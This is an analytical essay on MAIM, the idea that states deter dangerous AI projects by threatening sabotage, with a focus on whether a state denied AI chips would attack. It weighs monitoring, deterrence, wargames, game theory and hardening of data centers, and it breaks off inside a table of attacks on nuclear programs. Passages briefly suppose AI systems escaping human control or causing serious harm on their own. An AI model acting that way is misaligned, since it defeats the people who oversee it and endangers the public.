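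An episode at OpenAI supports Arnold's point. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so total computing power across the workloads OpenAI analyzed hardly changed. A satellite measuring heat from OpenAI's data centers would probably not have detected the shift.

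Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years would leave time to react, but perhaps not much. Intelligence agencies would have to gather evidence, persuade their leaders and prepare an operation while the technology kept changing. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling roughly every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find the abilities most relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure, even though they can test the models directly.

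Decentralization makes monitoring even harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, and several more laboratories in allied European countries. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted inspections will help once developers need fewer chips and their facilities are less centralized. Arnold points out that the tools for such inspections do not exist yet and may arrive after the dangerous work has begun.

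Spying can also raise tensions. An agent who can watch a project closely can often steal from it too, and the target has no good way to tell whether the agent came to watch or to steal. And a government that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect MAIM to help by encouraging talks and inspections. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger. But it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter, because a government that thinks it can hide its project has much less reason to fear sabotage.

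METR's work at Anthropic illustrates how hard the problem is. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They still would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of improvement were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, instead of double. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and left Anthropic's own researchers very uncertain too.

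The two organizations also differed over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

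A foreign agency with a few informants probably couldn't measure Anthropic's progress more accurately than METR did. It might do better with a simpler question that one well-placed employee could probably answer, such as whether people still choose the experiments. This somewhat supports Hendrycks and Khoja's choice of full autonomy as the line, though the answer might come late.

### Using threats to win inspections

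Abecassis finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope to do. A state can threaten to sabotage a dangerous project only if it can recognize one. If it needs inspections to recognize one, it cannot use the threat to obtain them.

Abecassis sees one way out. The state could threaten to attack targets it can already see, either ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, unless its rival admitted inspectors. Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects governments to resist such blackmail. The state would also have to examine very carefully whatever its rival agreed to show under pressure.

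Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process, in which governments start with the spying and sabotage they can already do, find the result uncomfortable, and come to prefer a system of mutual checks. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could begin alone, for example by threatening to attack any large underground data center, since it would see the construction long before anyone could train a model there.

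That example partly resolves the circularity, because a state can object to a building, or to a refusal to admit inspectors, without knowing what is happening inside. But such a threat covers harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. The rival also has to believe that a clean inspection would protect it, even though the visit would show inspectors where the site was weakest.

### Why delay might not be enough

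Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore a copy saved before it began. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread across many kinds of equipment before anyone switched off the power. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. It would also be hard to hit everything with missiles, and an open attack could lead to war. How long sabotage could delay a project is a separate, largely technical question.

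Abecassis has also watched players representing the United States and China sabotage each other in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis. Both sides usually slowed down but kept developing AI. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, but had not seen hacking or even missile strikes stop AI development in any exercise.

The threat of delay would be a weak deterrent if leaders expected superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage. They would surely accept a year's delay and some ruined equipment for that. To deter them, a rival would have to threaten much broader attacks, relying on punishment instead of denial, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous.

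Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and colleagues raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. The objection is that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that if rivals tie their threats specifically to an intelligence recursion, a racing state may choose a slower, less risky method. They also doubt that any real government would race at all costs once it understood how far others were prepared to escalate.

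The first part of this reply is stronger. A state that avoids a recursion can keep its data centers and sell ordinary AI services from them, so giving up that one method is a much smaller loss than losing everything. That also weakens the objection from Rehman and colleagues. But the second part relies on escalation beyond the AI project, which is the threat of punishment that Abecassis expected MAIM to need.

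### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven factors. They find four of the factors missing and consider the other three uncertain.

| What supports nuclear deterrence | How AI sabotage compares, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | No step in AI development is as unmistakable | Missing |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Developers could hide their work, and outsiders could misjudge its power | Missing |
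| Each side knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods or act without a clear operator | Missing |
| Weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what defenses future AI could break | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Developers could rebuild, move or protect their data centers | Uncertain |
| Weapons do not act by themselves | AI systems might escape human control | Uncertain |
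| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments yet think in terms of MAIM | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja find this kind of comparison unhelpful. They argue that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its assumptions often fit reality poorly, and that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. The reader who defended MAIM added that Wildeford and Delaney seemed to be discussing attribution of attacks *by* AI, whereas MAIM concerns attacks *on* AI projects. These replies answer the third and fourth rows fairly well. The reader conceded that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

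The argument in the last row is also hard to dismiss. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who has not heard of it. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people now regard AI training as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But if attitudes change too slowly, a government might dismiss a serious warning as a bluff.

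Wildeford and Delaney's most important point is that a state can deter maiming attacks. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. It already warned in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If so, the United States would have little reason to take China's threats of sabotage seriously.

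Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that vague red lines work. If the policy protects the power grid, it may also protect data centers, especially from an attacker who tries to cut off their electricity. Their example therefore supports the critics at least as much as it supports MAIM.

A nuclear response to a spoiled training run or a broken cooling system seems implausible. A state could keep its sabotage small and hidden, and the victim might never learn whom to blame. But hidden sabotage gives a rival little warning, and an open attack that sends a clear message also invites retaliation. MAIM depends on attacks that are obvious enough to be understood but mild enough to go unpunished, and its supporters have not shown how wide the range of such attacks is.

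### When an excluded state makes the threat

These critics mostly have the United States and China in mind, which are near-equals. A state denied chips would usually have less access to information about frontier AI and less to lose, which makes some of their objections stronger and others weaker.

A state without a leading AI industry has fewer experts who can interpret the intelligence its spies collect, so it would be more likely to mistake routine work for a recursion, or the reverse. But Arnold thinks Western laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which would help any state with a capable intelligence service.

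How serious Arnold's objection is depends on whether the coalition keeps training frontier models itself. If it trains them openly while denying chips to others, an excluded state can object to the training itself and need not measure how close the coalition is to a recursion. If the coalition announces that it has stopped, the excluded state has to check, and Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The objection is therefore most serious when the coalition also restricts its own training, even though that arrangement should worry an excluded state least.

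The threat of retaliation is probably weaker against an excluded state that has no frontier AI project to lose. Threats to its economy or armed forces could still deter a state without nuclear weapons. Russia could answer them with nuclear threats, so Wildeford and Delaney's argument is less convincing for Russia. A threat from a state with little to lose is also more credible, so Abecassis's fifth condition is easier to meet.

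Abecassis's argument about the stakes remains strong, and it applies to an enforced pause as well as to a race. To get chips, an excluded state would have to threaten enough damage to outweigh what the coalition hoped to gain by withholding them. A coalition that imposed the pause because it feared human extinction would probably tolerate a great deal of sabotage before giving in.

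## The case that such threats make war more likely

A state that threatens sabotage and fails to deter its rival must back down or attack. Some critics of MAIM worry mostly about the attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published in the same month as Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, warned that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

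### How a threat of sabotage could start a war

Rehman and colleagues worry most about a mistaken attack. Because outsiders can barely tell when a project is about to succeed, governments would be almost paranoid in watching each other's laboratories. Leaders would tend to act too soon if they thought that doing so would only cause a crisis, while waiting too long would mean losing their independence.

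The victim could also misread the attack. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may seem more hostile than the attacker intended. A government that suddenly lost a large data center and the power plant beside it might reasonably suspect that a wider assault had begun.

Time pressure would make such mistakes more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which restates and extends the commentary, Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. Mazarr offers this as a reason why MAIM would not deter a fast racer, but it also gives the rival a reason to strike early, because the opportunity might not last. Better defenses also encourage an early strike, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortifying data centers.

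Nuclear deterrence eased this pressure, because a leader whose weapons would survive a first strike could risk doubting a radar warning. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic, since it relies on a constant threat to attack first. Mazarr admits that both sides in the Cold War also experimented with weapons and plans for a first strike. But their senior leaders understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

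Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Governments often resist coercion even when giving in would harm them less, partly because they expect further demands. Delaney suggests American leaders might reject a slowdown that served their own interests because accepting it under threat would look weak. They could save face by saying they had slowed down out of concern for safety, which would be easier after a private warning than after a cyberattack that everyone had noticed.

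Mazarr also finds the threat hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Even so, a government could attack a few sites in the hope of gaining time, and a war could follow whether or not the attack achieved much. The number of targets is debatable, since Delaney regards AI computing power as very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. Disabling one site might be enough to interrupt a single training run, but ending a great power's AI development would probably require hitting a great many.

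### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to complaints about poor visibility, that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and not from MAIM. They also reject the charge of coercion because they regard a threat to sabotage a bid for dominance as self-defense.

Other papers support their view of the source of the danger. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and calls it especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also starts from the possibility that AI will radically change the balance of power, and develops a framework for judging when states feel pressure to attack preventively. Both arguments apply even if no one adopts MAIM. A race would also leave governments less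 time to calm a crisis or negotiate limits.

It is less clear how much danger the race creates by itself. Researchers disagree widely about the likelihood of preventive war over AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues are among those who rate it highest. Mazarr sees little sign that either the American or the Chinese government thinks in terms of preventive war yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if one side suddenly faced the prospect of strategic defeat.

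MAIM could make that change happen sooner. Delaney lists policies for people who favor MAIM, including making China more concerned about a race to superintelligence and preparing war plans in case leaders suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI development. A more worried government might negotiate, but it might also use such plans. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments will eventually have little difficulty justifying sabotage to people at home and abroad. If so, leaders will lose one of their present reasons for restraint. A government that has publicly drawn a red line also looks weak if it does nothing when a rival crosses it.

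The race may therefore give a state a motive to attack, and MAIM makes the attack easier to order. But MAIM also provides for regular talks, inspections and milder responses than missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would hurry to build a verification system without strong pressure.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the alternative. MAIM might well make war less likely than a race that nobody tries to control, but it almost certainly makes war more likely than if rivals held back without threatening each other. *Against racing to AGI* compares deterrence with racing but cannot determine which carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

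### When only missiles are left

The risk of war also depends on which kinds of sabotage remain possible. Hendrycks and colleagues treat missiles as a last resort and expect hackers and insiders to carry out most of the sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* questions how long hackers and insiders will be able to do so.

A leading AI project, especially one with government backing, would probably have much better security than today's laboratories. It could use large numbers of its own AI systems to find and fix software flaws, and AI-assisted surveillance to catch disloyal staff. As these defenses improved, hidden sabotage and cyberattacks would stop working, and a rival that still wanted to stop the project would have to fire missiles at it.

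A state could then no longer do a little damage, wait for the response and decide what to do next. It would have to either accept the project or commit an open act of war, possibly against a nuclear power.

*Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical state that notices its rival has begun to hide its most advanced AI work, and wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most powerful system yet. To keep its threat credible, the state considers firing missiles at the site. Delaney adds that China apparently cannot launch its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that shows the United States they carry no nuclear warheads. American leaders would have about half an hour to guess whether the attack was nuclear.

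The danger could arise well before every AI project was secure, as soon as one important rival found that it could not break in or that its cyberattacks did too little damage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that states with excellent hackers have rarely caused severe damage to chosen targets, even in wartime. A state might therefore turn to missiles sooner than MAIM's supporters expect.

Chip denial could push a state toward physical attacks even if it did not want to escalate. If a lack of chips makes it fall behind in hacking, it will lose its milder options first. If it also lacks long-range missiles, it might use agents inside the coalition or attack data centers that the coalition's companies run in nearby countries.

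The argument assumes that AI will help defenders more than attackers, and *Against racing to AGI* accepts that nobody knows whether it will. If attackers keep pace, cyberattacks will remain a practical alternative to missiles. Even very good security software would not stop every employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The argument is best understood as a warning about where MAIM may end up, and it gives MAIM's supporters a serious reason to oppose the strongest security.

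### Restraint and resilience in place of threats

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and both become harder to cripple in case either breaks the promise. The proposal is based on a different forecast of how superintelligence will arrive.

Mazarr expects advanced AI to develop through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. An AI might far surpass human programmers while making slower progress in biology or military strategy, where cause and effect are harder to work out. Scientific ideas would still take time to test, and new weapons would take time to manufacture. Developers will also probably need new kinds of models, and different countries may find different ones. If this is right, a state will never face a single moment at which it has to attack or submit.

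Mazarr thinks a long series of smaller emergencies is the more likely danger. A group might use AI to invent a pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause serious harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centers would do little about most of these.

The strategy begins with reassurance. The United States would adopt a formal doctrine of not attacking Chinese AI projects, and China would make a matching commitment. The two would cooperate against threats both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI-based capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Mazarr sees these promises as a basis for further agreements, but does not expect them to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

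Better intelligence would support the promises. American agencies would try to learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, detect accidents and misuse quickly, and trace attacks to their source. A government that can tell an accident from an attack is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country.

Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind. A state that stays close to its rival has less reason to take desperate action.

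Resilience is the most important element. For AI infrastructure, this means dispersing, concealing and defending sites, and keeping enough spare capacity to continue after an attack. For society as a whole, it means stronger computer security and better disaster recovery plans. The United States would also keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack its AI industry without being punished. Mazarr compares this to nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

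Under the plan, each side would try to hide its own data centers while learning as much as possible about the other's. If both hid their sites well, neither would have the knowledge that is supposed to reassure it. Inspections might solve this, but they would reveal much of what each side was trying to hide.

Mazarr's forecast of gradual change is also open to doubt. It fits the present, when people still set the priorities at the leading laboratories, but if AI systems took over the research completely, one country's lead might grow within months. Mazarr says the strategy has shock absorbers for that situation. They would help a state survive an attack on its data centers, but it is less clear that they would help it against a rival whose AI systems could design weapons better than people can.

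Mazarr's strategy suits two powers that are roughly equal, so it works poorly when one side is denied chips. The coalition could promise not to attack the excluded state's AI projects, but it would already be holding them back by denying chips. The excluded state could not reassure itself by keeping pace, and it would have to trust the coalition's restraint when it felt weakest.

### Riding out the arrival of advanced AI

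Mueller, who co-wrote the 2025 commentary, later helped develop a strategy that relies less on a rival's promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid disaster however the race to artificial general intelligence turns out, and to keep as many options as possible afterward, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

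They trace the danger to a belief that the first state to build such an AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That belief encourages states to race and could encourage them to attack whoever is ahead. The Rideout strategy is meant to reduce both the value of being first and the fear of being second. The United States would protect its AI industry well enough for it to keep working through an attack, and would develop defenses against new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. If China used AI to design a much better swarm of drones, for example, the United States would aim to field a countermeasure before China could exploit the advantage.

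*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review, describes some of the strategy's proposals. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for military uses of AI that could upset the balance between states. A Strategic AI Response Agency, working with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, would help the armed forces adapt more quickly. The strategy also includes hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key people.

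According to the review, the strategy rejects large attacks on AI infrastructure because they could set off a catastrophic war. It also rejects an American sprint, which would be worthwhile only if the United States finished first, the benefits came quickly and lasted, no rival attacked in the meantime, and society coped with the disruption. Each condition may be plausible, but a government that needs all of them to hold is taking a large risk.

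According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller are inconsistent about what intelligence gathering can detect. They doubt that a state can tell when a rival is about to reach artificial general intelligence, yet their strategy requires the state to spot dangerous new uses of AI early. The difference between these two tasks answers part of the objection. A new missile defense has to go through visible tests, and an army has to train with its new drones. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which may give no warning at all.

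A more basic objection is that some leads may be too large to withstand. If AI systems began to design their own successors and improved very quickly, each American countermeasure might arrive after the rival had advanced further. Frelinger and Mueller expect a smaller advantage from being first, partly because organizations take time to put new technology to use and followers can often catch up. Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja on the same point. If a lead in AI turns into military dominance within months, resilience will not be enough, and a frightened rival will have good reason to consider sabotage. If it takes years, the rival can respond in other ways, and the case for sabotage is much weaker.

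### Whether to harden data centers

The RAND strategies would make AI infrastructure harder to attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues would leave it exposed. Delaney lists opposing policies for supporters of MAIM and supporters of an American race, which shows how far apart these choices are.

| | For people who prefer MAIM | For people who prefer an American race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Build in remote places and stop short of the strongest computer security | Harden sites in advance and invest in training across many sites |
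| China's beliefs | Make China more concerned about the risks of racing | Convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it |
| Military preparation | Draw up plans for halting a rival's AI development | Promise severe retaliation for maiming attacks |

Delaney recommends some measures to both groups, including research on verification and on keeping AI under control. Both groups would also benefit if the American government watched its own laboratories more closely.

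The two groups may disagree less about computer security for now than the table suggests. Delaney's limit is level five on a five-level scale, at which a company can effectively resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. *Against racing to AGI* reported in 2025 that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. Companies at level two or three could improve a good deal, and keep out many criminals and weaker states, before reaching the level that worries MAIM's supporters.

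They disagree sooner about physical protection. Delaney's lists also leave out people who want strong defenses but no race, which is roughly the position of Mazarr and of Frelinger and Mueller. An outsider cannot easily tell these motives apart, because a cautious government and an ambitious one might build identical underground data centers, and both would call them defensive.

The military case for hardening data centers is stronger against an excluded state than between equals. Equals can each leave their data centers somewhat exposed in return for the other doing the same, but a state with no frontier project has nothing comparable to expose, so a coalition that left its own data centers open would mainly be making attacks easier. Good protection would stop a small group of agents or a few cheap drones from halting months of work. It would also give the coalition's leaders less reason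 to retaliate, because they could repair minor damage and carry on. Better computer security would make it harder for the excluded state to steal the models that chip denial is meant to keep it from matching.

Hardening data centers could look to other states like preparation for a bid for dominance. A government that planned to build superintelligence and expected interference would probably start by burying its data centers, spreading out its chips and hiding what they were doing. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues against the Rideout strategy on the grounds that Beijing could read American hardening as evidence of offensive intent. An excluded state would have even more reason for suspicion, since the coalition had already cut off its chip supply.

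The excluded state could also follow the construction on satellite images, so it would know roughly when its missiles would stop being useful. It would be most tempted to attack just before then. Hardening might therefore make the coalition safer in the long run but less safe during construction.

Spare transformers, backup power and more guards should cause less alarm than burial or concealment. They help a site survive a small attack or recover from one, but they don't hide its work or put it beyond the reach of a great power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state reveals its intentions when it hardens its sites and also refuses to negotiate. On that view, a coalition could protect its data centers without sending the same signal if it admitted inspectors. Inspectors might discover weak points, but this would be less dangerous for a well-protected site than for an exposed one. The coalition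 would do best to offer inspections before it started building, while the excluded state was still deciding how to interpret the work.

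## Would a state denied chips choose sabotage?

The first disagreement about sabotage is over motive, since a state able to wreck a rival's data center may still prefer to leave it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to attack a rival that races toward superintelligence, while Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks that way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme of the research on preventive war over AI and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the other.

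There is little direct evidence. The United States has denied China its best AI chips since 2022, and no one has publicly shown that China sabotaged an American AI project in response. This counts somewhat against the idea that being denied chips motivates a state to sabotage. But for most of that time Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, which may have weakened the motive, and good sabotage would look like a software bug, so it could have gone undetected.

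### Delaney's three steps under chip denial

Delaney reaches the 25% estimate by multiplying the chances that China comes to expect near-total loss of power (70%), that its attacks then delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and that the United States then backs down (60%). The first two alone give a 42% chance of a serious attack. Even that probably understates the chance of some sabotage, because it excludes smaller attacks, such as a hack that ruins three weeks of training.

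Chip denial would change all three steps. Delaney defines near-total loss of power as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. China would expect such a loss only if it expected a wide gap in AI, and a shortage of chips widens that gap. But the shortage could also make China slower to see the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Researchers with few chips have good reason to work on other designs, and might underestimate what the coalition could do with more computing power.

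Patell and Guest divide the same fear into three beliefs: that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy its adversaries as independent states. A government that doubts any of these, or expects the advantage to be temporary, may hold back from sabotage. Chip denial supports the second belief because it slows everyone else, and probably the third because it shows that the coalition will restrain rivals when it can.

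The coalition could not easily reassure anyone by pointing out that private companies do the work. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about this matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly fears a disarming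 strike might still attack to prevent it.

Chip denial would probably change the second step, the decision to attack, the most. One of Delaney's main reasons for doubting that China would attack is that it may expect to keep up, either by following American developers closely or by stealing their models. Effective chip denial removes that expectation. The same reasoning explains why Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack. But this step also requires the ability to cause six months of delay, which Russia or Iran might find harder than China would.

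The third step would probably become less likely. Delaney expects the United States to consider a deal partly because China might limit its own AI in return. A state without chips has little AI to limit, so it has less to offer.

Suppose, for illustration, that chip denial raised the first figure to 80% and the second to 70%, and lowered the third to 45%. The overall estimate would stay at 25%, but the chance of a serious attack would rise from 42% to 56%. The real increase might be smaller because the steps are linked. As Delaney notes, a state that expects its victim to escalate is less likely to attack. If the coalition visibly stopped its own training, the first figure should fall sharply, and the other two would matter much less.

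### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the race for artificial general intelligence could tempt states into war. They mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their framework has four variables, which Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version that RAND later published:

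1. How the balance of power is likely to shift.
2. How well the available kinds of preventive attack would work.
3. What those attacks would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

The risk of sabotage is greatest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first state to stay ahead. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

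Denying a state chips makes sabotage more likely on three of the four variables. The state can expect a larger and more lasting shift in power. It has less to lose by attacking, because it has no frontier project. The coalition is already making a demand and enforcing it, so the state doesn't have to imagine what a stronger coalition might demand. The second variable, whether an attack would work, depends mostly on factors other than chip denial.

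Even so, Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent one. An excluded state that attacked the coalition would be trying to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely of the two cases.

A state that already has the AI knows what it is worth and may be able to stop others easily, while a state that lacks it would have to attack a stronger opponent over a danger it can only guess at.

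The finding also suggests that the coalition itself might attack. If an excluded state secretly built a large data center from smuggled or domestic chips, the coalition would have to tolerate it or stop it by force. Using force would be an attack to preserve a monopoly, at least if the coalition had kept its own frontier models. A government that expected such a strike might sabotage the coalition in revenge, or threaten in advance to do so.

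*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version, keeps both conclusions. They rest on reasoning about scenarios, so they include no number to compare with Delaney's. They also concern war, which could be very unlikely even if hidden sabotage were fairly common. This difference may explain much of the apparent disagreement between Delaney and Burdette.

### Sabotage as a game

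*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study a race between the United States and China. In its first model, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries would see the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

A table with made-up payoffs shows why. The numbers are what one state gains, and its rival faces the same choice.

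| | Rival refrains | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 3 | 0 |
| State sabotages | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gains one more point by sabotaging. The rival reasons the same way, so both sabotage and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play usually lets players sustain cooperation by punishing cheating, but a race to superintelligence may be an exception because the winner might never have to fear punishment. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which includes the growing danger that someone misuses the AI, loses control of it or lets it spread.

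In the table's terms, chip denial is arguably a form of sabotage that the coalition has already chosen. That puts the excluded state in the right-hand column, where it gets 0 if it accepts the denial and 1 if it hits back. But these payoffs leave out any further response. If the coalition would retaliate and the excluded state would lose more than one point as a result, it does better not to hit back. The model gives no way to estimate that loss, which matters more than anything in the model.

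The result also changes if a state gains less from attacking a restrained rival than from mutual restraint. If the 4 in the table were 2, a state that trusted its rival to refrain would have no reason to attack. This game, called a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one hostile. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that building nuclear weapons may be a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them against a state that can retaliate looks more like a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, an excluded state would attack mainly because it expected the coalition to do something worse.

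Root's models therefore show that mutual sabotage is a coherent outcome, given certain stakes. They are weaker evidence about what a state denied chips would do, because they describe a race between two powers that can sabotage each other, whereas in this case only one side has a frontier project.

### What players do in exercises

Crisis games let people make the choice themselves. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies competing to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and a facilitator decided what each action achieved.

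Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the game. Hacking was widespread, especially for spying. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then took military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Earlier in the game, players used force mostly over Taiwan. They seem to have stolen while they still hoped to compete and fought when they were about to lose. Abecassis has seen a similar pattern of covert sabotage in other exercises, though it seldom halted anyone's AI development.

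These games have serious weaknesses as evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper on its results. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and the groups that booked games were mostly students, think tanks and companies. Players also knew the game was about to end, so a losing team could start a war without facing the consequences.

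The standard game also leaves out teams that can neither develop advanced AI nor regulate those who do, an omission that matters even more here. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried including such teams in early versions but dropped them because they had few actions available and rarely affected the outcome. The losing bloc in Intelligence Rising is a close competitor with frontier laboratories of its own, so it resembles China more than Russia or Iran.

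Exercises at RAND suggest that leaders' beliefs affect how they respond to AI crises. Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions, in each of which policymakers, researchers and company leaders responded to one of nine crises. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who thought the first state to build artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage wanted the American government to respond more aggressively, even if it had to bypass its normal procedures. This matches Burdette and Demelash's prediction, but the players were advising the United States, which is not denied chips.

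Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the moderator's judgment, not a decision by the Chinese team, but it raises the possibility that a state denied chips would go after the factories that make them instead of the data centers that use them.

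Rivals can also misread each other's intentions. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Rivals might similarly misread a coalition that halted its own training, particularly if it moved chips or guarded its sites more heavily at the same time.

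### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs offer the best historical comparison, because governments have often feared that a rival's bomb would permanently shift the balance of power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The table lists the main attacks from that survey and adds the 2025 strikes on Iran. The last column is a rough judgment of overall military power at the time.

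| Attacker and target | Date | Setting | Attacker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies on German heavy-water production in Norway | 1942–44 | War | Comparable |
| Iran on Iraq's Osiraq reactor | 1980 | War | Comparable |
| Israel on Iraq's Osiraq reactor | 1981 | Peacetime raid | Stronger |
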